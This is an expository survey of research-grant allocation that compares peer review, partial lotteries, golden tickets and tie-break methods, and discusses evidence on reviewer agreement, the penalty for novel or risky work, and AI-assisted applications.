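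Lotteries do well when merit is fixed and reviewing is expensive. In a 2014 model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, the funder announces a threshold and asks applicants to state their merit. If anyone claims to be above the threshold, the funder checks the highest claim and pays that applicant if it is true. If nobody does, the funder draws lots. Applicants have no reason to exaggerate, because the funder would check a false claim before paying. The draw saves the cost of a review when applicants probably differ too little in merit to justify one. The more a review costs, the more often the best rule uses a draw.

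The answer changes when applicants can improve their projects. Suppose an applicant can bring her proposal up to the required standard at a cost equal to 60 per cent of what the grant is worth to her. She will do it if that guarantees her the grant, but not if it only gives her a 50 per cent chance in a lottery. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) show that when the funder wants only exceptional projects, its best rule can be a fixed cutoff with no randomness. The funder sets this cutoff above the standard it would accept, to make applicants work harder.

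This is the best argument that a lottery weakens incentives, but in the main version of that model, the funder can afford to pay everyone who is good enough. Most proposals for lotteries concern cases where good applications far outnumber grants and many applicants who do the extra work still get nothing.

Lotteries may also attract weaker applicants. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Adda and Ottaviani in which researchers apply only if their chances justify the effort. A noisier selection process makes success depend less on merit, so more people with weak projects apply. These extra applications take up some of the time that a lottery saves each applicant.

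Myers (2022) replied to Gross and Bergstrom that lotteries may not help if writing proposals also benefits people other than the applicant. Only benefits to others reduce the waste, because an applicant responds to a higher *k* by putting more work into the proposal until her net loss is the same. In the example, applicants put in a total of 0.94 units of effort per grant under the competition for 15 grants and 0.57 under the partial lottery. The competition does as well as the partial lottery if each unit of effort brings colleagues about 0.28 units of benefit. That seems high for a document that few people read, though perhaps not for one that a whole team plans together.

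### Judging plans and judging results

Applicants can also change the question they propose to study. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) compare reviewing proposals with reviewing finished work. They assume that the more an experiment changes what scientists believe, the more valuable it is.

Before a definitive experiment tests a hypothesis, reviewers give it a probability *r* of being true, and the researcher gives it a probability *p*. One of the model's measures scores a belief by its squared distance from the truth. By this measure, the amount reviewers learn from the experiment is (1 − *r*)² if the hypothesis is true and *r*² if it is false.

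When reviewers judge the proposal, they weight these outcomes by their own expectations. They expect to learn

*r*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)*r*² = *r*(1 − *r*)

which is largest when *r* is 0.5. If they lean strongly one way, a surprise would teach them a lot, but they don't expect one. So advance review favours questions that reviewers consider evenly balanced.

A researcher who is thinking about publication uses her own expectations about the result but still has to change the reviewers' minds. The experiment's value to her is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². In the table, she is 90 per cent sure of the hypothesis.

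| Probability that reviewers give the hypothesis | What reviewers expect to learn | What she expects reviewers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

A researcher would most like to test a hypothesis that her colleagues doubt, because she expects to prove them wrong. But she has a better chance of winning a grant if she proposes a question that they think could go either way. This is true even if reviewers lack the bias against novelty that studies of real panels have measured. When experiments aren't definitive, she will also avoid the most unpopular hypotheses, because colleagues who are nearly certain would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke.

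Reviewers often disagree with one another as well. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field in which 70 per cent of scientists are convinced that there is no life on Mars and 30 per cent are convinced that there is. Suppose someone proposes an experiment that could settle the matter. If reviewers score the proposal by what they themselves would learn, they all expect to learn nothing, and it scores 0. If they score it by the share of the field that would change its mind, the larger camp answers 30 per cent and the smaller camp 70 per cent, for an average of 42 per cent. A funder could therefore make its panels less cautious about controversies by telling reviewers to judge what the field would learn, which costs much less than replacing the panel. This would not help a lone dissenter, though, because everyone else in the field agrees and would expect almost nobody to change their mind.

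The model doesn't determine whether the researcher or the reviewers are right. If the doubtful hypothesis in the table really has a 20 per cent chance of being true, the reviewers' figure of 0.16 is correct and they should prefer the balanced question. If the real chance is above 35 per cent, the doubtful question is the better choice. A lottery would let the researcher propose it at no disadvantage, but it would do the same for people who are equally confident in bad ideas. The benefit therefore depends on how often confident dissenters are right, which Polanyi and Gillies disagreed about.

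Some evidence suggests that researchers hold ideas back. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of scientists who received money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for Covid-19 research. Asked what they would do with steady, unrestricted funding, 78 per cent said they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44 per cent said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. These answers are stated intentions, and all the respondents had already won a grant.

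### Why rewarding results discourages risk

Funders could avoid proposals altogether by rewarding finished work, an option Gross and Bergstrom raised in 2019. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) presents a later model in which such rewards can discourage researchers from taking risks, where risk means the chance of ending up with nothing to publish. A researcher who is sure of an unpopular hypothesis may not consider her project risky in this sense.

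Each researcher chooses an effort *e* and a level of risk *z*, both between 0 and 1. In the main example, the chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *z*), and a published result is worth *z* on average. Expected output is therefore *ez*(1 − *z*), which peaks at 0.25 when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5.

Other scientists see a researcher's results but not her effort. The scientific community pays more for a publication than for a failure, because researchers who received the same reward either way would have no financial reason to work. But a project may fail because of bad luck rather than laziness, so this rule also penalises unlucky researchers. Under a flat payment for any publication, a researcher working at full effort gets paid 90 per cent of the time for a project with a risk of 0.1 and half the time for one with a risk of 0.5. She will choose the safer project, although it produces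 an average of 0.09 units of science, compared with 0.25 for the riskier one.

Much larger rewards for major discoveries would restore the incentive to take risks, but they would also make careers precarious. Scientists largely set these rewards themselves, through hiring and prestige, and they prefer a compromise between encouraging risk and keeping careers secure. In the example, this compromise produces about 0.203 units of science, 19 per cent below the maximum of 0.25. An outside planner could reach the maximum, but researchers would be worse off. If effort were visible, the community could reach it without making researchers worse off, by giving everyone who worked hard the same reward.

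The model exaggerates the problem by giving each researcher a single project, since a career of many projects spreads the risk. But the same caution can arise even if nobody responds to incentives. In the simulations of *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), laboratories that earn more credit become more common, and risk-taking is more likely to spread when its successes earn more credit.

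Lotteries and baseline funding protect researchers whose risky projects fail, because neither makes money depend on results. For the same reason, neither gives researchers a financial incentive to work hard. Landscape models leave out this drawback because they assume researchers work whenever they have money.

Funders can take a middle course. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder supports every first-time applicant and renews only those who did the work. In another model, by Manso, the way to encourage risky work is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success, for example through longer grants. Myers and Tham's survey of US professors found that longer grants encourage riskier projects, but only among professors with secure jobs. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's view that researchers avoid risk to protect their livelihoods.

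### When polished applications become cheap

The contest model assumes that a strong proposal takes a lot of work, and AI is making that less true. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes using PRISM, a free writing tool from OpenAI. The researcher gave it the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a failed application. After about twenty more prompts, the researcher thought the draft could win funding with a bit of polishing, though no panel scored it.

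The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), 5 per cent of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2018.

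Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who carried out this analysis, think AI played a significant part but say they can't yet determine how much. People may also apply more often because money is scarcer. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to Britain's main public funder rose by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants halved. Together these changes cut an application's chance of success by over 70 per cent. Science|Business reports success rates as low as 2 per cent in some calls of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Denmark's science minister blamed AI for the pressure on her country's funders, but the article also gives other causes.

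Making proposals easier to write may not save researchers any time. If AI cut the work needed for a proposal of any given strength to a tenth, the winners in the contest for 15 grants would still have to keep out the same rivals, who would still give up 0.71 units of research for a grant. Everyone who competes would therefore write a proposal about three times as strong, and the waste would stay at 0.63 per grant.

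The outcome is worse if AI makes it as easy to write well about a poor idea as about a good one. The waste then rises to 0.71, and the gain falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for the competition and from 0.28 to 0.17 for the partial lottery. The best ideas still win, but only because of the model's assumption that their owners want the grant more. If everyone wanted it equally, for the salary or the prestige, the funder could learn nothing about an idea from the strength of its proposal.

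There may also be a limit to how strong a proposal can get. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees describes a "quality compression" in which the worst applications improve while the best stay the same. If anyone can reach the top standard with almost no effort, everyone will apply, reviewers won't be able to separate the applications, and the competition will become an unplanned lottery. In the contest example, this would raise the gain to 0.50 per grant if every idea were genuine. With three worthless applications for every genuine one, the gain would be about 0.13, and the funder would still pay for all the reviewing.

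When proposals take little effort to write, a planned lottery would at least avoid the work of reviewing proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. But a partial lottery needs some way to decide who qualifies, and it can no longer rely on the effort of applying to keep weak ideas out.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in July 2025 that it would not accept applications substantially developed by AI. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans unenforceable. They want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to applicants' track records, and to use AI to help compare those records. This would bring back the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's 2024 model, because a track record lists publications and omits the risky projects that failed. Newcomers would also find it harder to compete.

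AI may be changing the ideas in proposals as well as the number submitted. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of each proposal's abstract a language model had written or altered, and measured how much the abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the year before. The sample included 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 published awards from NSF and NIH, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

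Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's proposals with one another. Awards with high AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than awards with low use at NSF, and about 4 points lower at NIH. Proposals with high use were also 4 percentage points more likely to be funded at NIH, with no clear difference at NSF. Having a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed how distinctive they were, so the lower distinctiveness probably reflects more than a shared writing style.

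The headline about reduced originality overstates the evidence. Qian and colleagues say they found associations and did not establish causes. Researchers may, for instance, rely on AI more when writing up routine ideas. The confidential proposals also came from only two universities. But if AI does draw applicants towards recently funded work, a lottery will lead to less exploration than Avin's model suggests.

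### Reviewing the flood

Reviewers can save time with AI too, and the two sides may reinforce each other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this for research papers. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. People gradually switch to whichever option benefits them more. Superficial review makes acceptance-oriented work more rewarding, and a large volume of such work makes careful review more tiring.

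Suppose acceptance-oriented work is more rewarding once more than 40 per cent of reviews are superficial, and superficial review is more rewarding once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. A field that starts with 20 per cent of each will end up with neither, while one that starts with 70 per cent of each will end up with only acceptance-oriented work and superficial review. A reform aimed only at reviewers may then fail, because careful review stays unrewarding until enough authors change too. Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers, so their model describes how a field could become trapped but does not show that any field is.

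Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated several ways to handle the growing number of submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. The authors estimate that the 2026 round took 184,000 hours of expert time, at three full reviews per paper. They based the amount of review error in the simulations on two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers.

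Restricting who may submit achieved little. A rule that another conference, ICLR, has adopted for new authors saved about 4 per cent of reviewing hours. Limiting each lead author to two papers saved 24 per cent, but authors held back about 6 per cent of the very best papers.

A staged process did better. An AI system first removes papers that are badly written or contain basic errors. Researchers who submitted other papers then rank short summaries, and only the 30 per cent of papers that reach the final stage get full reviews. This process took 3.4 hours per paper instead of 6 and accepted 95.5 per cent of the papers ranked between the top 3 and top 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under the current system. Arbuzov and colleagues had to assume how accurately people can rank summaries, but the staged process still did better when that assumption was wrong by a fairly large amount.

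A grant agency could copy this by asking for a short outline first, but this would mostly save reviewers' time. NSF's two-stage competition hardly reduced applicants' work. The simulation also defines a paper's quality as whatever its readers' judgments have in common. If all readers share a dislike of unfamiliar work, that dislike counts as good judgment in the model, so the simulation's figures don't show whether a staged process would let more exploratory projects through.

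## How well do real reviewers recognise good and unfamiliar work?

Agreement is the easiest thing to measure about reviewers because it only requires several people to score the same proposal, but reviewers can agree and still be wrong. A funder choosing between merit selection and a lottery also needs to know whether high-scoring projects turn out better and whether unfamiliar projects get the scores they deserve. Avin's model assumes that reviewers judge every project within their vision range perfectly and can't judge anything beyond it.

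### How much reviewers disagree

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, obtained the scores that 45 Australian panels gave to 2,705 medical research proposals in 2009. The National Health and Medical Research Council funded 620 of them. To see how much the results depended on who sat on each panel, the researchers created slightly different panels by drawing at random from the real members' scores, with repeats allowed, and checked which proposals would have won.

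Only 255 proposals won every time, and 1,662 lost every time. The other 788 sometimes won and sometimes lost, including 365 of the 620 actual winners (59 per cent) and 423 of the actual losers.

The 59 per cent includes every winner that lost with even one of the redrawn panels, so a grant that would almost always win counts the same as one that would lose half the time. It is therefore not the share of grants decided by chance. However, the members of each real panel had heard the same two spokespeople for each proposal, which probably made their scores more alike. Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than the redrawn ones did.

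Other studies measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It is 1 if reviewers always give the same proposal the same score, and 0 if two reviewers of one proposal agree no more than reviewers of different proposals. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers score 25 proposals in a simulation of the NIH process. They estimated a reliability of zero and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

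However, the NIH had already funded all 25 proposals. Reviewers who can easily tell weak proposals from strong ones may still disagree about how to rank the strong ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top two-thirds of applications, the standard estimate of reliability fell to zero.

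Part of that fall comes from their method, because they chose the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Pier's reviewers, by contrast, scored proposals that other people had selected. If scores and errors follow bell curves, new reviewers of the top 18 per cent should still have a reliability of about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how accurately the original panels chose. Pier and colleagues' margin of error runs from 0 to 0.14, so their result is as consistent with weak agreement about good proposals as with none.

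Newer data from Norway give similar figures. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?*. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. Correcting for reviewers who were always generous or always harsh would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Disagreement was about 15 per cent higher among specialists in an application's subject than among other reviewers, perhaps because specialists noticed more to argue about or received harder cases.

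These figures show how much a funder would lose by ignoring the scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals competing for 200 grants, the winners' average value would be 1.40 with perfect scores and 0 with a lottery. With a reliability of 0.61, as at the NIH, it would be 1.09. Doubling the number of reviewers from three to six would raise the reliability to 0.76 and the winners' average value to 1.22. Real scores are noisy, but selecting by them still works much better than a lottery.

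If all reviewers share a dislike of unfamiliar work, this calculation counts that dislike as good judgement, as Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation does. Adding more reviewers would not correct this.

Reviewers also seem better at recognising weak applications than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent for top-scoring ones. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because when few applications reach the top band, reviewers can agree well overall and still often disagree about which ones belong there.

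### Do better scores predict better results?

Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for about 130,000 NIH grants in a 2015 study, which Science in the Classroom reprinted with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* Grants with better scores tended to produce more influential work, even after Li and Agha allowed for applicants' publication histories. This suggests that reviewers learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from a list of the applicant's papers.

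Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) and concluded that the scores poorly predicted which of the better-rated grants would be productive. The two results are compatible, because with 130,000 grants researchers can detect a relationship much too weak to help a panel choose between two good proposals.

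Lauer and colleagues (2015) found that panel rankings at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, barely predicted which grants would lead to at least one paper among the most cited tenth. Wang (2026) summarises the study, which covered 6,873 grants funded over thirty years, in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. The area under the curve, a standard measure of such predictions, was 0.52. This means that if we pick at random one grant that led to such a paper and one that did not, there is a 52 per cent chance that the panel ranked the successful one higher, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

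All of these studies covered only funded grants, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer may correctly reject hundreds of hopeless proposals, but the studies can't count those decisions because nobody sees how the rejected projects would have turned out. The funded proposals also all had high scores, so they differ less from one another than the full set of applications does.

In the example of 1,000 proposals, suppose the scoring errors are as large as the differences in true value, and citations have a correlation of 0.5 with true value. Across all 1,000 projects, the scores would rank a highly cited project above another one about 69 per cent of the time. Among the 200 funded projects, they would do so only about 59 per cent of the time, even though the reviewers are just as accurate.

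So Lauer and colleagues' result of 0.52 doesn't show that reviewers were guessing. But restricting the sample in this example lowers the figure only to 0.59, so their result still suggests that the panels ranked the strongest proposals poorly, or that citations are an even rougher guide than I assumed.

The same institute provides rare evidence about proposals below the funding line. When it received extra money from an economic stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, it funded 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have excluded, alongside 458 that met the cutoff. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none. Still, the institute apparently lost little by funding proposals somewhat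 further down its list.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar proposals

Avin based his vision range on the fall in scores for highly novel proposals in an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016). They assigned proposals to evaluators experimentally, so the fall was not simply due to novel proposals going to harsher reviewers. They measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject terms were new to the medical literature.

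The experiment is good evidence that novelty itself lowers scores, at least when little is at stake for the evaluators. It doesn't show that the scores were wrong, because that depends on how the projects would have turned out, and novel proposals may fail more often.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied real decisions with more at stake. They followed 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015 and checked whether the grants were renewed. About 45 per cent were. They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it had produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the researcher, the institution and the grant.

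| Sign of risk | What it measures | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The gap in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work without citing its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | How many pairs of topics are new to the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
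| Standing out | How many pairs of topics no other grant holder in the same review group was studying | 4.0 points lower |

Standing out is the closest of these to distance on Avin's map, and it has the smallest penalty. Researchers far from their peers were renewed about a tenth less often, whereas the merit selection rule in the model would never fund them. This suggests that reviewers' support declines gradually with distance. But everyone in the study had already won a grant, so the study leaves out proposals that reviewers found too strange to fund at all. In a policy paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed using the NIH's confidential records to test whether first-time applications face the same penalty.

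Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty raised the chance of renewal about as much as risk lowered it. They counted a pair of topics as novel if the two topics had first appeared together in medical research within the previous three years. Such a pair may already be fashionable, so a project that counts as novel may still be familiar to reviewers.

Selection could also produce this result. If reviewers are especially strict with novel first applications, the few that get through will be unusually good and should do well at renewal. A reward for novelty at renewal is therefore compatible with the penalty that Boudreau and colleagues found for novelty in new proposals.

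Reviewers may be right to penalise risk, since some risky projects are bad bets. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited later work from risky renewed grants more often than later work from safe ones. They infer that risky grants had to meet a higher standard, but the same pattern can arise when the standard is equal. Suppose the values of safe grants are spread evenly between 4 and 6, those of risky grants evenly between 0 and 10, and the NIH renews everything above 5. The renewed safe grants are then worth 5.5 on average and the renewed risky ones 7.5.

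Their stronger argument is that the penalty was larger for new investigators, about whom reviewers have the most to learn. If reviewers took the value of exploration into account, we would expect them to tolerate more risk in these cases.

### One enthusiast against the panel

Funders usually average reviewers' scores, which makes it hard for a proposal that divides the panel to win. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson and colleagues (2023), argues that this works against novel ideas, because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A golden ticket is meant to correct this by letting one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

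Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use one. In Swiss data, Wang found that 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. It is harder to establish whether a lone supporter tends to be right. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. But they could study only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063, which would rarely have included an application with one enthusiast and several doubters.

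Wang avoided this problem by studying papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Authors often post or publish rejected papers elsewhere, so other researchers can still cite them. The main sample contains 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale.

Wang imagined that the conference could accept a few more papers each year, and ranked the rejected papers by several rules. The main comparison increased the number of accepted papers by 10 per cent each year, which created 686 extra places in total. Wang compared the chosen papers' citations over about two years with the average result of a lottery among all the rejected papers. Citations are expressed as percentiles, so a paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than 60 per cent of that year's submissions.

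| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Difference from a lottery, in percentile points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Average scores were therefore informative even among papers that the conference had rejected. Lone support did about as well as a lottery. Wang decided to treat differences of less than 5 points as negligible, but only after seeing preliminary results. By that standard, lone support and the lottery were equivalent with 10 per cent extra places, but the data were not sufficient to show equivalence with 5 per cent.

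Lone support here means the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, after removing what the average score and the number of reviewers could predict. The rule tests whether one reviewer's enthusiasm adds any information beyond the average. Wang also tested this by pairing papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data, papers with such a reviewer did about as well as those without, with a difference of 0.2 points.

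These results weaken the theory behind golden tickets, but they don't show that real reviewers would use the tickets badly. A reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on a favourite proposal, and choosing papers by their highest single score did almost as well as choosing by the average. The reviewer might also know something that the scores don't reflect. Evidence from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, is mildly encouraging. Its programme directors can choose projects themselves and tend to favour those that divide reviewers, and Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found no significant reduction in short-term performance.

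### What citations and conference papers leave out

Wang could find no citation record for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers in the sample. Average scores kept their advantage under three assumptions about these papers. Without any such assumption, however, lone support could have done anywhere from 31 points worse than a lottery to 30 points better.

Percentiles are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason to want a golden ticket. Suppose one rule picks ten papers at the 60th percentile, while another picks nine at the 50th and one at the very top. The first rule has the higher average percentile, 60 compared with 55. But if the top paper has 5,000 citations and the others have about ten each, most funders would prefer the second rule. Wang acknowledges that a rule can look no better than a lottery on average and still find more exceptional work.

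Citations also come from much the same community as the reviews. If researchers in a field share a dislike of some approach, they will give it low scores and seldom cite it, so the scores will look accurate. Two years is a short time for an unfamiliar idea to win people over, although average scores did even better in the papers Wang could follow for three years.

A more basic difference between conference papers and grant proposals is that reviewers can read a paper's results but have to guess what a proposal's will be. We would therefore expect scores to predict less for proposals, especially unfamiliar ones. Wang's sample also contains only work that somebody had already found the means to do, so it can't include the projects that matter most in Avin's model, which never happen because no funder supports them.

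### Which problems a draw would solve

Disagreement between reviewers is mainly a reason to improve the scores, since a lottery discards the useful information in them along with the noise. A funder could use more reviewers or, as Hesselberg and colleagues suggest, clearer criteria and more structured reviews, though they expect only small gains. A lottery is easier to justify near the funding line, where proposals have almost the same score and further discussion may not be worth the effort. Graves and colleagues suggested sorting proposals into certain winners, certain losers and a middle group that enters a lottery.

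The penalty for unfamiliar or risky work is also a reason to improve scoring first, because a funder that knows the size of the penalty can correct for it. A lottery among all applicants would remove the penalty too, but Wang's results suggest it would discard useful information about which proposals are good.

Funders rarely know how large the correction should be, and a lottery would help by providing unbiased evidence. If the heart institute had drawn its 165 extra grants by lot from the proposals below its cutoff, their results would have shown how good such proposals usually are. Because the institute's staff selected the grants instead, the results may show only that the staff chose well.

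## What kinds of partial lottery exist, and what have trials shown?

Funders that use lotteries draw lots at different points in the selection process, and the timing determines which proposals can benefit. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, sorted the schemes then in use by how much they leave to chance. All the schemes involved some peer review, and the researchers knew of no funder that had ever simply drawn lots among all applicants.

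The most cautious design is a tie-break. A panel ranks the proposals as usual, and a draw decides only between those at the funding line that the panel can't separate. The Swiss National Science Foundation does this, as do Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and funders in Norway and Ireland.

Other funders set a quality bar and draw lots among the proposals that clear it. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed this "modified lottery" for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When the NIH designed its review system, it could fund more than half of all applications. By 2016 some of its institutes funded about a tenth, and at that rate one hostile reviewer is often enough to keep a proposal from being funded. Fang and Casadevall think panels can still tell which proposals have merit but can't rank the best of them. New Zealand's Health Research Council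 and the British Academy use this design. The Volkswagen Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation add a bypass: they fund the panel's favourites directly and draw lots among the rest of the good proposals.

The draw can also come before the review. In the Freiraum programme of the German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, applicants send in a few paragraphs, a draw determines which of them write full proposals, and reviewers choose among those proposals.

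Finally, a funder can reserve the draw for proposals that its reviewers can't judge, as Avin's triage does. Real funders don't know where their reviewers' knowledge ends, so they need a sign of it. *Focal randomisation* (Brezis, 2007) suggests using disagreement among referees. The funder accepts the projects that all referees rank at the top, rejects those that all rank at the bottom, and draws among those on which they differ. Brezis expects referees to differ most about inventions, whose future uses nobody can foresee, and less about improvements to known technology.

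### Ten projects under each design

Brezis illustrates the idea with ten projects, three referees and enough money for four grants. Each project has a true value that the referees don't know. The table lists the projects by average score.

| Project | Referees' scores | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190, 190, 190 | 190 | 190 |
| B | 150, 160, 200 | 170 | 200 |
| C | 110, 120, 140 | 123 | 140 |
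| D | 105, 115, 145 | 122 | 145 |
| E | 90, 100, 140 | 110 | 170 |
| F (invention) | 60, 80, 130 | 90 | 130 |
| G (invention) | 30, 80, 160 | 90 | 310 |
| H (invention) | 60, 80, 90 | 77 | 90 |
| I | 70, 80, 80 | 77 | 80 |
| J | 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 |

G is by far the best project. Two referees rate it poorly, while the third, who is more imaginative, ranks it third of the ten. The same scores lead to very different results depending on where the lottery is placed in the selection process.

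| Design | Certain winners | Projects in the draw | Chance that G wins | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, by average score | A, B, C, D | None | 0% | 675 |
| Tie-break among averages within 15 points of the funding line | A, B | C, D, E for two grants | 0% | 693 |
| Bar at an average of 100, then a draw | None | A to E for four grants | 0% | 676 |
| Bar at an average of 90, then a draw | None | A to G for four grants | 57% | 734 |
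| Draw six projects, then fund the best four by score | None | All ten for six places | 43% | 706 |
| Focal randomisation | A, B, D | C, E, G for one grant | 33% | 742 |
| Triage, if the funder can recognise inventions | A, B | F, G, H for two grants | 67% | 743 |
| Draw among all applicants | None | All ten for four grants | 40% | 598 |

The tie-break does slightly better than peer review because it sometimes funds E, which the referees underrate a little, but it can never fund G. A bar helps G only if it is low enough, and lowering it from 100 to 90 makes more difference than adding the draw.

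Focal randomisation is less precise than it looks. Brezis includes E in the draw even though no referee ranks it in the top four. If only C and G were in the draw for the last grant, the expected total would be 760.

All of these gains depend on G's value. If G were worth only 90, the average score the referees gave it, every design that can fund it would yield less than peer review. Wang's data on rejected conference papers showed little sign that disagreement among real referees hides projects like G, though average citation ranks could miss a rare one.

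### How the Swiss foundation decides what counts as a tie

Exact ties are rare when many people score each proposal, so a funder that breaks ties by lot has to decide how close proposals must be to count as tied. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a statistical way to decide this. After panel members score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), the method has five steps.

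1. A model estimates the quality of each proposal and the uncertainty of that estimate. It corrects for panel members who usually mark harshly or generously.
2. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the chances that each rival is better.
3. It adds an interval that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the proposal's true rank.
4. The foundation sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
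5. It funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals overlap the line draw lots for the remaining grants.

Suppose there are three proposals, X, Y and Z. Y has a 20 per cent chance of being better than X, and Z has a 10 per cent chance, so X's expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If Z has a 40 per cent chance of being better than Y, Y's expected rank is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and Z's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. If there is money for two grants, the funding line is Y's expected rank of 2.2. X ranks clearly better than that and gets the first grant, while Y and Z are close enough to the line to draw lots for the second.

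Heyard and colleagues tried the method on the foundation's fellowship round of February 2020. After an initial screening, five panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. The method would have required no draw in the humanities, social sciences or biology. The medicine panel and the panel for the other sciences and engineering would each have drawn lots among four proposals for two grants, so chance would have decided 4 of the 32 awards.

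The draw was this small partly by design. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent interval "a political choice" that keeps the groups small, and a wider interval would send more proposals to the draw. Their recommended version of the model also assumes that scores are equally noisy for every proposal. A proposal that splits the panel therefore gets no wider a margin of error for its quality than one with the same average score on which everyone agrees, so the method ignores the disagreement that focal randomisation relies on.

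In simulations with known true ranks, the method ranked proposals more accurately than simple averages (mean squared error 3.7 versus 4.3). This result supports the first two steps, which produce the ranking, but it isn't evidence about the draw.

### Two newer rules

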